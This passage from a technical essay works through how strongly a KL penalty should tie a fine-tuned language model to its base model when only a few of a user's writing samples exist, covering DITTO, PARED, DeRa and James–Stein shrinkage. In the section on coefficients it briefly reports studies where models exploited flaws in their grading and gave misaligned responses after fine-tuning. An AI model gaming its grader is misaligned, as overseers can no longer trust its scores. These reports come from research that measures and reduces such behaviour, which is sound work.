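| GPT-4, seven examples in the prompt | 63.9 | 53.7 |
| Mistral, no examples | 27.3 | 18.1 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 31.9 | 19.4 |

DITTO's lead was statistically significant in every case except on emails and blogs against GPT-4 with examples. The judge was fairly reliable. When Shaikh and colleagues gave it texts by two human authors, it picked the right one 82% of the time.

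People agreed with the overall ranking. Sixteen volunteers each supplied four demonstration emails and then chose between outputs without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, plain fine-tuning 55.5%, GPT-4 with examples 51.6%, and GPT-4 with prompts the volunteers wrote themselves 46.9%. So four to seven demonstrations were enough to beat the alternatives, but none of these comparisons tested DITTO's output against the author's real writing, so we can't tell how large a gap remained between the two.

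### The shape of the curve

Shaikh and colleagues also trained DITTO on fewer demonstrations for the ten email and blog authors. Compared with one demonstration, the average gain in an author's win rate was 5% with two demonstrations, 11.9% with three and 15.39% with seven.

Under n/(n + n0), each demonstration should add less than the one before, but here the third added 6.9 points and the second only 5. To compare the whole curve with the formula, we can assume that the win rate rises in proportion to the weight on the data, then calculate what fraction of the total gain from one to seven demonstrations was reached by the second and by the third.

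| | By two demonstrations | By three demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 32% | 77% |
| n0 = 1 | 44% | 67% |
| n0 = 4 | 31% | 52% |
| n0 = 20 | 20% | 39% |
| Constant B | 58% | 78% |

No single n0 fits the results. The result for two demonstrations implies an n0 of about 3, while the result for three demonstrations implies an n0 close to zero.

DITTO may not be a fair test of the formula, which assumes that the objective sums over demonstrations. DITTO trains on batches of about 24 pairs, with the same β and the same number of updates however many demonstrations there are, so an extra demonstration does little to reduce the weight of the reference model. If B is constant, more demonstrations help only by averaging out noise, and the error falls in proportion to 1/n. The last row of the table, which shows this case, matches the result for three demonstrations but not for two.

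We would also see a slow start followed by faster progress if the model were choosing between competing interpretations of the user's style. But a difference of two points, averaged over ten authors, is weak evidence for that. The win rate also may not be proportional to the weight on the data. The curve shows diminishing returns after the third demonstration, but all these accounts predict that, so we can't use it to tell which is right.

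The gain over prompting tended to be larger for authors whose demonstrations resembled one another, with a correlation of 0.42. Shrinkage would explain this, because consistent demonstrations have a smaller σ² and therefore a smaller n0. But with no more than 20 authors, the correlation could be due to chance.

### Two tests of the pull itself

In one variation, Shaikh and colleagues replaced the reference model with the current model at every round. DITTO's win rate on emails and blogs fell from 70.1% to 45.8%, the largest drop of any change they tried. Generating all the rejected responses at the start, instead of new ones each round, lowered it to 57.3%.

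The formula for the reward-tilted distribution suggests why the moving reference did so badly. If every round reaches its optimum and the reward stays the same, each one multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β). After T rounds the result is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(Tr(y)/β),

where π_ref is the reference at the start. This is the same as dividing β by T. DITTO's 40 updates make four rounds, so moving the reference would be like cutting β from 0.05 to about 0.01. In practice ten updates are unlikely to reach the optimum and the comparisons change between rounds, so the equivalence is only rough. Shaikh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which is what a weaker pull would cause with seven demonstrations.

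The other test examined whether a pretrained Mistral would be easier to adapt than the instruction-tuned version, whose style might be too strong for a few examples to undo. It was harder to adapt. Against DITTO, the pretrained model won 9.4% of comparisons with the demonstrations in its prompt and 10.4% after fine-tuning on them. DITTO was running on the instruction-tuned Mistral, so these comparisons changed both the method and the starting model. Still, Shaikh and colleagues report that the instruction-tuned model lost less ground when they adapted it in the same two ways. They conclude that a handful of demonstrations can't teach both a personal style and how to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned model's default style is a bias, but its other habits are useful, and seven demonstrations are far too few to replace them.

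One of the researchers also compared four demonstrations with up to 500 choices between pairs of responses. When the original instruction-tuned model wrote the pairs, training on all 500 choices brought no improvement relative to DITTO. When a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations wrote them, 500 choices were still not enough to match DITTO. These data come from one person, but they fit the theory of learning from scores, in which a user's feedback helps little if the model never produces the behavior she wants.

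### Examples in a prompt

For examples in a prompt, *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* offers a formula for the whole curve. Let P+ be the probability of an example under the intended task, P− its probability under the alternatives, and ρ+ and ρ− their prior probabilities. After n examples, the predicted probability of the next one is

[ρ+(P+)^(Kn+1) + ρ−(P−)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ+(P+)^(Kn) + ρ−(P−)^(Kn)].

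This is the average of P+ and P−, weighted by how probable each reading has become. The constant K lets an example count as more or less than one unit of evidence, since some examples are longer or more informative. The number of examples needed for even odds is now ln R/(KD), because K multiplies the evidence per example. When the intended task starts out improbable, the curve rises slowly at first, as in the earlier jokes example, whereas n/(n + n0) rises fastest at the beginning.

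The first tests used small transformers trained from scratch on sequences from five artificial processes. When fitted to the whole curve, the Bayesian formula had an average error of 2.8% of the mean probability, about the same as three non-Bayesian formulas. When it was fitted to only the first 5% of each curve, its error on the rest was 4.9%, compared with 6.2% for a power law and 8.1% for a logistic curve. The fitted priors were also roughly equal, as they should have been, because the five processes were equally common in training.

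On seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, its average error was 16.3%, compared with 16.0% to 16.8% for the other formulas. These averages cover reasoning benchmarks and tests of personality and safety, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The paper therefore concludes that the models' behavior is compatible with Bayesian learning, but does not claim to prove that they learn this way.

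The paper also fine-tuned the small transformers on one of the five processes and fitted the formula again. The fitted prior for that process jumped once the training set passed a certain size, and larger models needed more data to reach that point. This looks more like a choice between readings than gradual averaging. However, even the smallest training set was equivalent to 1% of five passes through the pretraining data, far more than a handful of demonstrations.

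With real writing, fine-tuning on seven demonstrations worked better than putting the same seven in the prompt. Mistral's win rates were 46.9% and 40.4% with prompting, and 56.8% and 73.9% with plain fine-tuning. Adding examples to GPT-4's prompt brought uneven gains and never came close to matching DITTO. Wang and colleagues similarly saw little change between two and ten samples. This may be because K is small for style in a prompt, but Shaikh and colleagues didn't fit the formula, and they attribute the result to strong priors from the models' earlier training.

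### From 500 to 4,000 demonstrations

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) compares two much larger sets of demonstrations. Its method, PARED, infers a reward from demonstrations and uses it for reinforcement learning. PARED describes each response by eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the shares of five topics, and length. A logistic classifier learns to tell demonstrations from the model's own responses using these numbers, their squares and their products. The reward is the log of the classifier's probability that a response is a demonstration. Training includes a reverse KL penalty and refits the classifier as the model changes, to make the classifier's weaknesses harder to exploit.

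GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. The model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The figures below are the percentage of comparisons it won against its original version, excluding ties, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Method | 500 demonstrations | 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 57.9 | 79.0 |
| PARED from the original model | 64.6 | 72.1 |
| PARED after fine-tuning | 65.5 | 85.8 |

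With 500 demonstrations, PARED did better than plain fine-tuning, but with 4,000 it did so only when it started from the fine-tuned model. This is the usual bias-variance trade-off. PARED's classifier has only 44 coefficients and an intercept to estimate for each audience, so it needs less data, but it can't detect anything about the demonstrations that the eight numbers leave out.

The original model would win half its comparisons with itself, so the curve starts at 50%. If the gain over 50% is proportional to n/(n + n0), the results imply an n0 of about 2,500 for plain fine-tuning and about 320 for PARED from the original model. Both methods used the same demonstrations and base model, so n0 would depend heavily on the training method. But two results can't test a curve with two unknowns, and the estimates are very uncertain. Varying only the result for fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations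 within its confidence interval, 54.0% to 61.7%, moves the n0 for fine-tuning between about 1,100 and 33,000.

The amount of training also differed for plain fine-tuning, which made a single pass through the data, so the larger set allowed up to eight times as many updates. Stopping early also keeps a model near its base, so part of the gain from 57.9% to 79.0% may come from longer training rather than more information. PARED used 1,250 updates for both sets.

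The same 4,000 demonstrations had very little effect on another model, Gemma 3 4B. After plain fine-tuning, it won only 50.1% of comparisons with its original version, although PARED then raised this to 61.8%. A number of demonstrations that suffices for one base model may have no measurable effect on another, perhaps because the second was already closer to what the judge preferred.

*Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (Szep, Rueckert and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence on how the best way to adapt a model changes with the amount of data. Methods that train only a small part of the network, such as LoRA, often match or beat full fine-tuning with fewer than 100,000 examples, and full fine-tuning becomes the better choice only with millions. This fits the idea that restricting change helps when data are scarce, but these datasets are far larger than a handful of demonstrations.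 Shaikh and colleagues tried full fine-tuning for a few of the authors in their study and found no significant difference from LoRA.

### Varying the number and the penalty together

None of these experiments varied both the number of demonstrations and the strength of the KL penalty, β. Shaikh and colleagues tried three values of β on one author from each collection, then used 0.05 for every author and number of demonstrations. Wiliński and colleagues used a β of 0.01 with both 500 and 4,000 demonstrations. LIMA had no KL penalty.

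The closest experiment counted a model's own successes instead of demonstrations. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained small models by reinforcement learning in thirteen settings. In every setting, the number of groups of attempts that included a success predicted the outcome better than the number of problems or attempts. One setting added a KL penalty toward the base model with β = 1, far above common values such as 0.04, and the outcome then depended more steeply on the number of groups with a success. However, the experiment tested only one penalty strength, and a success that the model finds for itself is by definition something it could already do.

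There appears to be no published study that varies both the number of demonstrations, n, and the strength of the penalty, so the central prediction of the shrinkage account remains untested for language models. If the users and the behavior stay the same, the best λ should not depend on n, because it represents σ²/τ². In code that averages the loss over demonstrations, the best coefficient is λ/n, so it should halve whenever the number of demonstrations doubles. Testing this would require training the same model on, say, 2, 4, 8 and 16 demonstrations from each of many users, trying several penalties at each size, and measuring how well the outputs match held-out writing from those users.

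## How should the strength of the KL penalty be set?

If we knew a user's true style, we could calculate the best penalty for her directly. Suppose her style consists of p traits, each with noise of variance σ² in a single email, and write d for the distance ‖θ − μ0‖ between her true averages and the base model's. The squared error, added up over all the traits, is on average

B²d² + (1 − B)²pσ²/n.

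Setting the derivative with respect to B to zero gives Bd² = (1 − B)pσ²/n. Since B/(1 − B) equals n0/n, the n cancels, and the best prior sample size is

n0* = pσ²/d².

The best λ therefore depends on how noisy the user's emails are and how far she is from the base model, but not on how many emails she supplies. With one trait and σ² = 1, the best λ is 16 for a user at a distance of 0.25, 4 at a distance of 0.5, and 1 at a distance of 1.

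A single λ shrinks every trait by the same proportion, including those on which the user differs from the base model. Suppose a user differs from the base model by 0.5 on two of 20 traits and matches it on the other 18. Then d² is 0.5 and n0* is 40. With four emails, B is 0.91, and the total error falls from 5 to 0.45. But the two traits that make her writing recognizable move only 9% of the way toward her emails. A developer who cares mainly about those traits should use a weaker penalty than the formula gives.

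Setting λ to twice or half its best value raises the average squared error by at most an eighth, whatever n is, but being wrong by a factor of ten can triple the error. A developer therefore needs only a rough estimate of d, though five emails may not be enough to get one.

### Averaged and summed losses

If code averages the loss over n demonstrations, a fixed penalty coefficient c is equivalent to λ = cn. Under a forward penalty, the base model then keeps a weight of c/(1 + c) however many demonstrations there are. To represent a fixed prior, c has to decrease as λ/n, with λ held constant.

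Suppose a developer tunes c on users with five emails and gets 0.8, which is right for n0 = 4. The table shows what happens if she keeps c at 0.8 as users at a distance of 0.5 supply more emails.

| Emails | Correct coefficient | Error with correct coefficient | Error with c = 0.8 | Error of plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.071 | 0.080 | 0.100 |
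| 20 | 0.2 | 0.042 | 0.065 | 0.050 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.020 |
| 500 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.050 | 0.002 |

At twenty emails the penalty already does more harm than good, and the error never falls below 0.049.

*Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same weight for models that learn to use tools from recorded sessions. With an averaged loss and a forward penalty, the training target for each demonstrated token puts weight c/(1 + c) on the base model's distribution and the rest on the token itself. This weight does not depend on the number of sessions, because each new session adds its own share of the penalty.

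A fixed coefficient makes sense if each demonstration is evidence about something different. In a set of medical facts, for example, the thousandth fact may be no evidence about the first, so each fact is a separate problem with n = 1. A user's style is different, because all her emails are evidence about the same few traits.

### Held-out demonstrations

The most common way to choose the penalty's strength is to train with several values and compare the results on data kept out of training. With five emails, a developer can train on four and predict the fifth, repeating this until each email has been left out once.

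For a single trait, we can work out which strength this procedure selects. The total prediction error is a quadratic function of 1 − B, and it is lowest at B = 1 whenever

|ȳ − μ0| < s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation of the user's emails. The developer would then ignore the emails entirely if their average is within one standard error of the base model. For a user at a distance of 0.5, whose best n0 is 4, this happens about 40% of the time with five emails. About another 19% of the time, the procedure selects an n0 below 1. With twenty emails, it recommends ignoring them about 11% of the time, and with fifty less than 1%.

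A developer can measure more than one trait in a language model by adding up the log probabilities of the hundreds of tokens in a held-out email. But one long email still doesn't provide as much evidence as many short ones.

Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty when prompts are few. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between a penalized reward measured on n prompts and its long-run value. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.66 with five prompts and 0.21 with fifty, even without a penalty and with unlimited responses to each prompt. A penalty multiplies the bound by 1 + 2βM, where M is the size at which log-ratios are clipped. With β = 0.1 and M = 10, the bound triples.

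Other users' data can make the choice of λ much less noisy. If a developer has a hundred emails from each of thirty writers, she can train on five emails from each writer, test on the other 95, and pick the λ that does best on average. This is a practical alternative to estimating τ² from the spread of users, and it also assumes that the new user resembles the earlier ones. Shaikh and colleagues did a minimal version of this when they tuned β on one author from each collection and used the result for the others.

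### Marginal likelihood

The marginal likelihood is the probability of the demonstrations averaged over the prior, and maximizing it needs no held-out data. A very weak prior spreads its probability over many models that fit the demonstrations badly, and a very strong one gives almost none to the models that fit well, so the marginal likelihood usually peaks in between. With one trait, though, maximizing it gives the same subtraction as before. The estimate of τ² is zero whenever the demonstrations' average is within one standard error of the base model, which is almost the same rule as for held-out emails.

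A network has millions of weights that could share one prior variance, so there seems to be far more to estimate it from. Computing the average over all possible weights isn't feasible, so researchers usually maximize a lower bound. For any distribution q over the weights,

log marginal likelihood ≥ E_q[log-likelihood] − KL(q || prior).

The two sides are equal when q is the exact posterior, but in a large network q has to be a much simpler distribution, such as a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction.

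Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2024), in *Learning the Regularization Strength for Deep Fine-Tuning via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, show that choosing by the bound can fail badly. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image classifier with millions of weights, on 1,000 images from ten classes, using a normal prior centered on the pretrained weights. They then compared two choices of q. Across a range of prior variances, the bound was higher for the one with 28.6% test accuracy than for the one with 87.3%.

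If the network has one million weights and the prior is fixed, making q's standard deviation 10% smaller than the prior's adds about 0.01 nats per weight to the KL term, or about 10,000 nats in all. The log-likelihood of 1,000 images can improve on random guessing among ten classes by at most 1,000 × ln 10, or about 2,300 nats. The bound is therefore higher if q stays almost as wide as the prior, but weights drawn from such a wide distribution classify badly.

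An accurate posterior would avoid most of this penalty because it would be narrow only in the directions that the images constrain and as wide as the prior in all the others. A q with a single width must be narrow in every direction if it is narrow in any.

Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2026), in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, prove a version of this for a regression model. With D weights and N examples, the best variance for q, as a fraction of the prior's, is about

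1 / (1 + RN/D),

where R is the ratio of signal variance to noise variance. With R = 1, a million weights and 1,000 examples, q keeps 99.9% of the prior variance. The exact posterior fits the data well in this model however large D is, so the fault lies in the simplified q and not in the marginal likelihood.

Their remedy is to multiply the expected log-likelihood by D/N. In the regression model, N and D then cancel, and q's variance becomes 1/(1 + R) of the prior's, or 50% in the example. In the count above, the factor is 1,000, so the images can contribute up to 2.3 million nats, far more than the 10,000. During training, the method sets the prior variance to q's variance plus the average squared distance the weights have moved. This is in effect empirical Bayes, with each weight treated as one of the many problems.

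The 2024 paper compares this method with a grid search that held out a fifth of the images. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over three training sets of each size.

| Training images | Toward pretrained weights: grid search | Toward pretrained weights: learned | Toward zero: grid search | Toward zero: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68.1% | 70.6% | 67.7% | 60.9% |
| 1,000 | 87.3% | 87.2% | 87.8% | 87.2% |
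| 10,000 | 95.3% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 91.2% |
| 50,000 | 97.1% | 96.8% | 97.2% | 93.2% |

With a prior centered on the pretrained weights, the learned strength did about as well as the grid search, and better with 100 images. On a set of pet photographs with ten images per class, it scored 86.6% against the grid search's 87.2%. With a prior centered on zero, it usually did clearly worse. Its main benefit is speed. In the later paper, which also covers other image networks and a text classifier, the grid search took 88 hours, while learning the strength took just over two.

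Harvey and colleagues defend the factor in two ways. First, the log-probability of a class label is never positive, so multiplying it by more than one can only lower the bound, which remains a lower bound on the marginal likelihood. The bound may be loose, but they argue that only its ranking of prior variances matters. Second, they describe the method as modeling a dataset D/N times as large, which happens to consist of D/N copies of each real example.

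Validity alone is a weak defense, since the original bound was also valid and ranked the two classifiers wrongly. The main objection to the method is that it counts each image 1,000 times in the example, although copies of an image contain no new information. The effective number of examples is always D, whether the developer has 100 images or 50,000. If she had five emails and an adapter with ten million weights, each email would count two million times. A posterior computed from such counts is far too certain, and in the regression tests the method underestimated the variance away from the data.

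Dividing the whole objective by D/N gives a better justification. It restores the ordinary likelihood and multiplies the KL term by N/D, so the penalty for precision is that of N average weights instead of D. Since N examples can constrain at most about N directions in a regression, this roughly corrects for q's single width. On this account, though, the factor compensates for a poor approximation and does not measure how much evidence the data contain. Harvey and colleagues acknowledge that D/N needs more theoretical support. They also found that the learned penalty practically disappears with much larger factors. All their neural networks were classifiers trained on at least 100 examples, so the method remains untested for fine-tuning a language model on a handful of emails.

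### When the model is wrong

Statisticians more often reduce the likelihood's weight by raising it to a power η below one before multiplying it by the prior, so that n demonstrations count as ηn. The base model's weight becomes n0/(n0 + ηn), as it would if λ were multiplied by 1/η.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, showed why this can be necessary. They fitted regression models that assumed constant noise to data whose noise varied. As the sample grew, ordinary Bayesian inference gave increasing probability to needlessly complex models. Their SafeBayes method goes through the data in order, adds up the posterior's average log-loss on each next observation for each candidate η, and uses the η with the lowest total. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) examines several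 other ways of learning η from data.

With five emails, SafeBayes has at most five such predictions to add up, so it is about as noisy as leaving out one email at a time. A developer may still have good reason to set η below one by hand. For example, if the noise in any two emails has a correlation of 0.2, five emails carry as much information as 2.8 independent ones. That corresponds to an η of 0.56, which raises λ from 4 to 7.2.

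The best exponent can also be above one. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) gives an example in which every available model gives an event a probability between 20% and 80%, but the event never happens. The best of these models gives it 20%. Each non-event favors that model over the 50% model by 0.47 nats, whereas data that really came from the 20% model would favor it by only 0.19 nats on average, so it is safe to learn faster than usual. The example doesn't support a factor of 1,000, however.

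### Changing the strength while generating text

Training a separate model for every strength is expensive. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, avoid it with a method called DeRa, which needs only the reference model and one tuned model. It relies on the reward-tilted distribution, in which the log-probability of a response is the reference model's plus r(y)/β, minus a constant. Replacing β with β/m multiplies the reward term by m. Since r(y)/β is also the difference between the tuned and reference log-probabilities, up to a constant, the model for the new strength is

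log π_new(y) = (1 − m) log π0(y) + m log π(y) + constant.

Models that differ only in β are therefore all geometric mixtures of the reference model and any one tuned model. If training raised the joke's probability from 1% to 50%, doubling the penalty (m = 0.5) would lower that probability to 9%, and halving the penalty (m = 2) would raise it to 99%.

The result is exact for whole responses, but DeRa only approximates it by averaging the two models' logits at each token, with weights 1 − m and m. To test this approximation, Liu and colleagues trained a summarization model with β = 0.1, used DeRa to approximate training at strengths from 0.2 down to 0.01, and also retrained the model at those strengths. A larger language model compared the summaries for 1,000 posts. DeRa's results closely matched those of the retrained models, and both showed that 0.1 was too strong.

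Running two models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, so Liu and colleagues suggest using DeRa to find promising strengths and then retraining at those. Large values of m also made the output worse. With m = 10, a chat model's answer to a question about fake credit cards began to lose coherence. In a task of rewriting arguments as natural prose, m = 2 reduced invented content, but at m = 5 the model copied the arguments word for word.

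For fine-tuning on demonstrations with a forward penalty, the corresponding mixture is arithmetic. If a developer has trained with λ1, then the optimum for a larger λ2 is

π_new = (1 − m)π0 + mπ, with m = (n + λ1)/(n + λ2).

With five jokes and λ1 = 5, the joke has a probability of 50.5%. Moving to λ2 = 20 gives m = 0.4 and lowers the probability to 20.8%, the same as training with λ = 20 from the start. The match is exact when the developer can set every probability freely, but Liu and colleagues tested only the geometric version, on models trained with rewards or preferences.

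DeRa makes it easy to try many strengths, but someone still has to judge which is best. When the demonstrations are five of a user's own emails, she may be the best judge, because she can read versions of a new email generated at different strengths and pick the one that sounds most like her.

### Coefficients in current work

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* uses a coefficient of 0.05 on a forward penalty, with 10,000, 30,000 or 100,000 training examples. It combines the penalty with Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which weights the loss on each demonstrated token by the probability the model currently gives it. The base model's share of the target therefore depends on that probability. The share is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.01), or 83%, for a token with a probability of 1%, and about 5% for a token at 90%. The base model has the most influence on the least likely demonstrated tokens, although that influence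 fades if their probability rises.

On medical questions, the penalty's advantage over DFT alone shrank from 12.8 points with 10,000 examples to 8.9 with 30,000 and 1.9 with 100,000, as a prior's value should when data accumulate. Accuracy with the penalty also fell slightly between 30,000 and 100,000 examples, which may mean that the coefficient should have been lowered as the data grew. The math results don't fit this explanation, because the advantage there was 1.0, −0.5 and 4.5 points.

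Ordinary fine-tuning with a KL penalty taught the model almost none of the medical material. It averaged between 31.0% and 31.9%, compared with 31.4% for the untrained model and up to 36.0% without the penalty. If this baseline also used a coefficient of 0.05, the simple formula would give the base model a weight of only 5%, which couldn't explain this result. In a sweep of the full method, coefficients around 0.1 worked best. In a separate comparison with another kind of anchor, accuracy with the KL penalty was stable across all coefficients tried.

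Sensitivity to the coefficient varies just as much elsewhere. It was very low in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), which reports scores of 90.6% and 91.2% on grade-school math for coefficients of 0.001 and 0.05, and 73.7% for both on a harder set. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tried weights from 0.01 to 1 on a reverse KL penalty meant to stop models from exploiting flaws in their grading. Without the penalty, models exploited these flaws 41.8% to 54.7% of the time. Even the smallest weight almost eliminated this, except under one prompt where the rate was still 7.6%, and larger weights mainly reduced accuracy.

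In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), by contrast, small coefficients had little effect. After fine-tuning, a Qwen model gave misaligned responses 29.6% of the time. A coefficient of 0.5 lowered this rate only to 26.3%, while a coefficient of 5 lowered it to 3.6% but also cut task accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. A coefficient that worked in one study is therefore a poor guide to what will work in another, especially when the loss, the direction of the penalty and the amount of data all differ.

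Li, Liang and colleagues vary the strength of the KL penalty within each demonstration. They have the frozen base model score every turn of a recorded session twice, once normally and once with a hint that reveals the turn's action. If the hint makes the rest of the turn much more predictable, training follows the demonstration closely. Otherwise, it stays nearer the base model. After training on 1,000 sessions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model solved 59 of 89 selected software problems, the same number as after plain fine-tuning, and kept more of its other abilities. On an older Qwen model, the method lost some performance on the target task. The rule may not suit a user's emails, because there the model should learn the stylistic choices that can't be predicted from a hint about content.

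### More than one reference model

A developer may have several plausible starting points, such as a formal assistant and a casual one. She can penalize divergence from each of them, with weights α_i that add up to one. For the reverse penalty, *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that this is equivalent to using a single reference, proportional to the weighted geometric mean

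Π π_i(y)^α_i.

For the forward penalty, the equivalent reference is the arithmetic mean Σ α_i π_i(y). Suppose the formal model gives the joke 1%, the casual one gives it 40%, and the weights are equal. The arithmetic mean is 20.5%, while the geometric mean is 7.6% after rescaling. With a geometric mean, one reference that gives a response very low probability can pull the combined probability close to zero.

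With fixed weights, however, either mean is still a single reference. Under a true mixture prior, we assume the user resembles one of the models but don't yet know which. We then use the demonstrations to update the weights, multiplying each model's weight by the marginal likelihood of the demonstrations under a prior centered on that model.

With λ = 5 and jokes in all five demonstrations, using a fixed arithmetic mean as the reference gives the joke a probability of 60%. Under a mixture prior, the first joke favors the casual model by 40 to 1, and all five together by about 540 to 1. This puts almost all of the prior's weight on the casual model, which raises the joke's probability to 70%. Choosing between references takes far fewer demonstrations than learning a style from scratch, so a few good references may help a developer more than a carefully tuned λ.

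She can approximate the weights without training by comparing the probabilities that the reference models give to the user's emails. Because an email has hundreds of tokens, the comparison will often seem to favor one model with near certainty. But the tokens aren't independent evidence about the user, so she should raise the probabilities to a power below one before comparing them.

### A procedure for five to fifty demonstrations

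1. Start from an instruction-tuned model. Shaikh and colleagues' experiments support this for personal writing. If there are several candidates, compare the probabilities they give to the demonstrations. That comparison follows from Bayes' rule, but the studies above did not test it on a handful of emails.

2. Add up the log-likelihood over demonstrations, or divide λ by n if the code takes an average. When new demonstrations arrive, keep λ the same and let the coefficient fall. This follows from the algebra, and experiments on language models have yet to test it.

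3. Choose λ using other users. Train on as many of their demonstrations as the new user has supplied, and test on the rest. Raj's results with ratings support estimating a prior from other people, but they did not involve a KL penalty. Without other users, λ = 5 is a possible starting point, since it gives the base model half the weight at five demonstrations and 9% at fifty. It is only a guess.

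4. Also train with a quarter of that λ and with four times as much. Finer steps would gain little if the normal model is roughly right. Where the method allows it, mixing the base and tuned models while generating can replace some of these runs. Liu and colleagues' tests support this for models trained on rewards, but not for models fine-tuned on a few demonstrations.

5. With fewer than about twenty demonstrations, let the user compare the outputs without knowing which strength produced them, and use held-out scores only to reject a clear failure. With more, choose by the probability of held-out demonstrations. The cutoff of twenty comes from the calculation for a single trait and is a matter of judgment.

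## When does the base model override the demonstrations?

Shrinkage hurts a user whose style is far enough from the base model's. To find out how far, write d for the distance between her true average θ and the base model's score μ0. Shrinkage has a lower error than the plain average when

B²d² + (1 − B)²σ²/n < σ²/n.

Collecting the variance terms on the right and dividing by B² gives d² < (2/B − 1)σ²/n. Since 1/B is 1 + n/n0 and n0 is σ²/τ², this simplifies to

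d² < 2τ² + σ²/n.

In the running example with four emails, the limit is a distance of √0.75, or about 0.87. For a user at a distance of 2, shrinkage has an error of 1.0625, which is 4.25 times the plain average's error of 0.25. The table shows the limit for other numbers of emails, along with the share of users beyond it if they follow the prior and the error with shrinkage as a multiple of the plain average's.

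| Emails | Limit | Users beyond it | Distance 0.5 | Distance 1 | Distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 1% | 0.20 | 0.68 | 2.60 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 8% | 0.50 | 1.25 | 4.25 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 14% | 0.83 | 1.25 | 2.92 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 15% | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.52 |

The limit falls as emails accumulate because the plain average becomes more accurate. For a very unusual user, the relative damage peaks when n is close to n0. With one email, the plain average is too noisy to be much better than the shrunken estimate, and with a hundred, the base model has little weight. A developer with a handful of demonstrations is therefore near the worst case for such a user.

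The percentages also hold only if users' styles scatter evenly around the base model. If the styles instead center on a point 1 unit away from the base model, with the same spread, 61% of users are beyond the limit with four emails.

### Why a low total error can hide a large individual one

James and Stein's guarantee applies to the total error over all users, so the estimates for a few users can still be much worse. A simulation in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* has ten true values, nine of them between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4. Shrinking toward zero reduced the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13. The errors for the nine ordinary values fell by a combined 2.95, but the error for the tenth nearly doubled, from 1.08 to 2.04.

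According to Efron and Morris, the expected error for one of k cases can be as much as k/4 times the plain average's. A rough calculation shows where this comes from. Suppose each user's average has a sampling variance of 1, k − 1 users match the base model exactly, and one user is at a distance D. The total squared distance S is then about k + D², so the estimated B is about k/(k + D²). Her squared bias is

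B²D² = k²D²/(k + D²)²,

which is largest when D² = k, where it equals k/4. With 100 users, someone ten standard errors from the base model would have about 25 times the error of her plain average. The total over all 100 users would still be about half what it was without shrinkage, so a developer who looked only at the total would see a clear success.

### Limiting how far an estimate can move

Roberto Clemente, the exceptional hitter in Efron and Morris's baseball data, batted .400 over his first 45 at bats. The James–Stein estimate for the rest of his season was .290, but he hit .346. In 1972, Efron and Morris had proposed a compromise for such cases, the limited-translation estimator. It follows the James–Stein estimate but never moves more than a fixed number of standard errors from the player's observed average.

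For the baseball players, they let each estimate move at most 0.68 standard errors from the player's own average. James–Stein had moved Clemente's by 1.56. The limit changed the James–Stein estimates for only the top four and bottom three hitters. It cut the largest possible expected error for any one player from 4.60 to 1.52 times that of the plain average, and in theory kept 80% of James–Stein's improvement over the plain averages. The table shows the effect on Clemente and on Thurman Munson, who started the season badly.

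| | First 45 at bats | James–Stein | Limited translation | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .351 | .346 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .218 | .316 |

The limit helped Clemente and hurt Munson, who was a good hitter with a poor start. It raised the total squared error in the baseball data from James–Stein's 5.0 to 5.8, but a looser limit, designed to keep 90% of the savings, lowered it to 4.5. Similarly, someone whose four emails are far from the base model may have an unusual style or may have supplied four unusual emails.

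In the running example with four emails, a limit of one standard error is 0.5. With that limit, a user at a distance of 2 would have an error of about 0.5 instead of 1.06. No user could have more than twice the plain average's error, because the limit keeps the squared bias from shrinkage to at most σ²/n.

### Priors that let go of distant targets

A limit imposed by hand looks arbitrary, but a different prior has much the same effect. At the peak of the posterior, the estimate satisfies

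θ̂ = ȳ − (σ²/n) × s(θ̂),

where s is the slope of the negative log prior. For a normal prior, s is (θ̂ − μ0)/τ², so the pull toward the base model grows in proportion to the distance. For a double exponential prior, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of μ0, the slope has the same size everywhere. For a Cauchy prior, which has much heavier tails, the slope rises at first and then falls toward zero.

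Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, compare these three priors on what they call the Clemente problem. They point out that widening a normal prior doesn't solve it, because that weakens the pull on every player in the same proportion. They find that the double exponential prior behaves like limited translation, while the Cauchy prior's influence gradually disappears as the conflict between the prior and the data grows.

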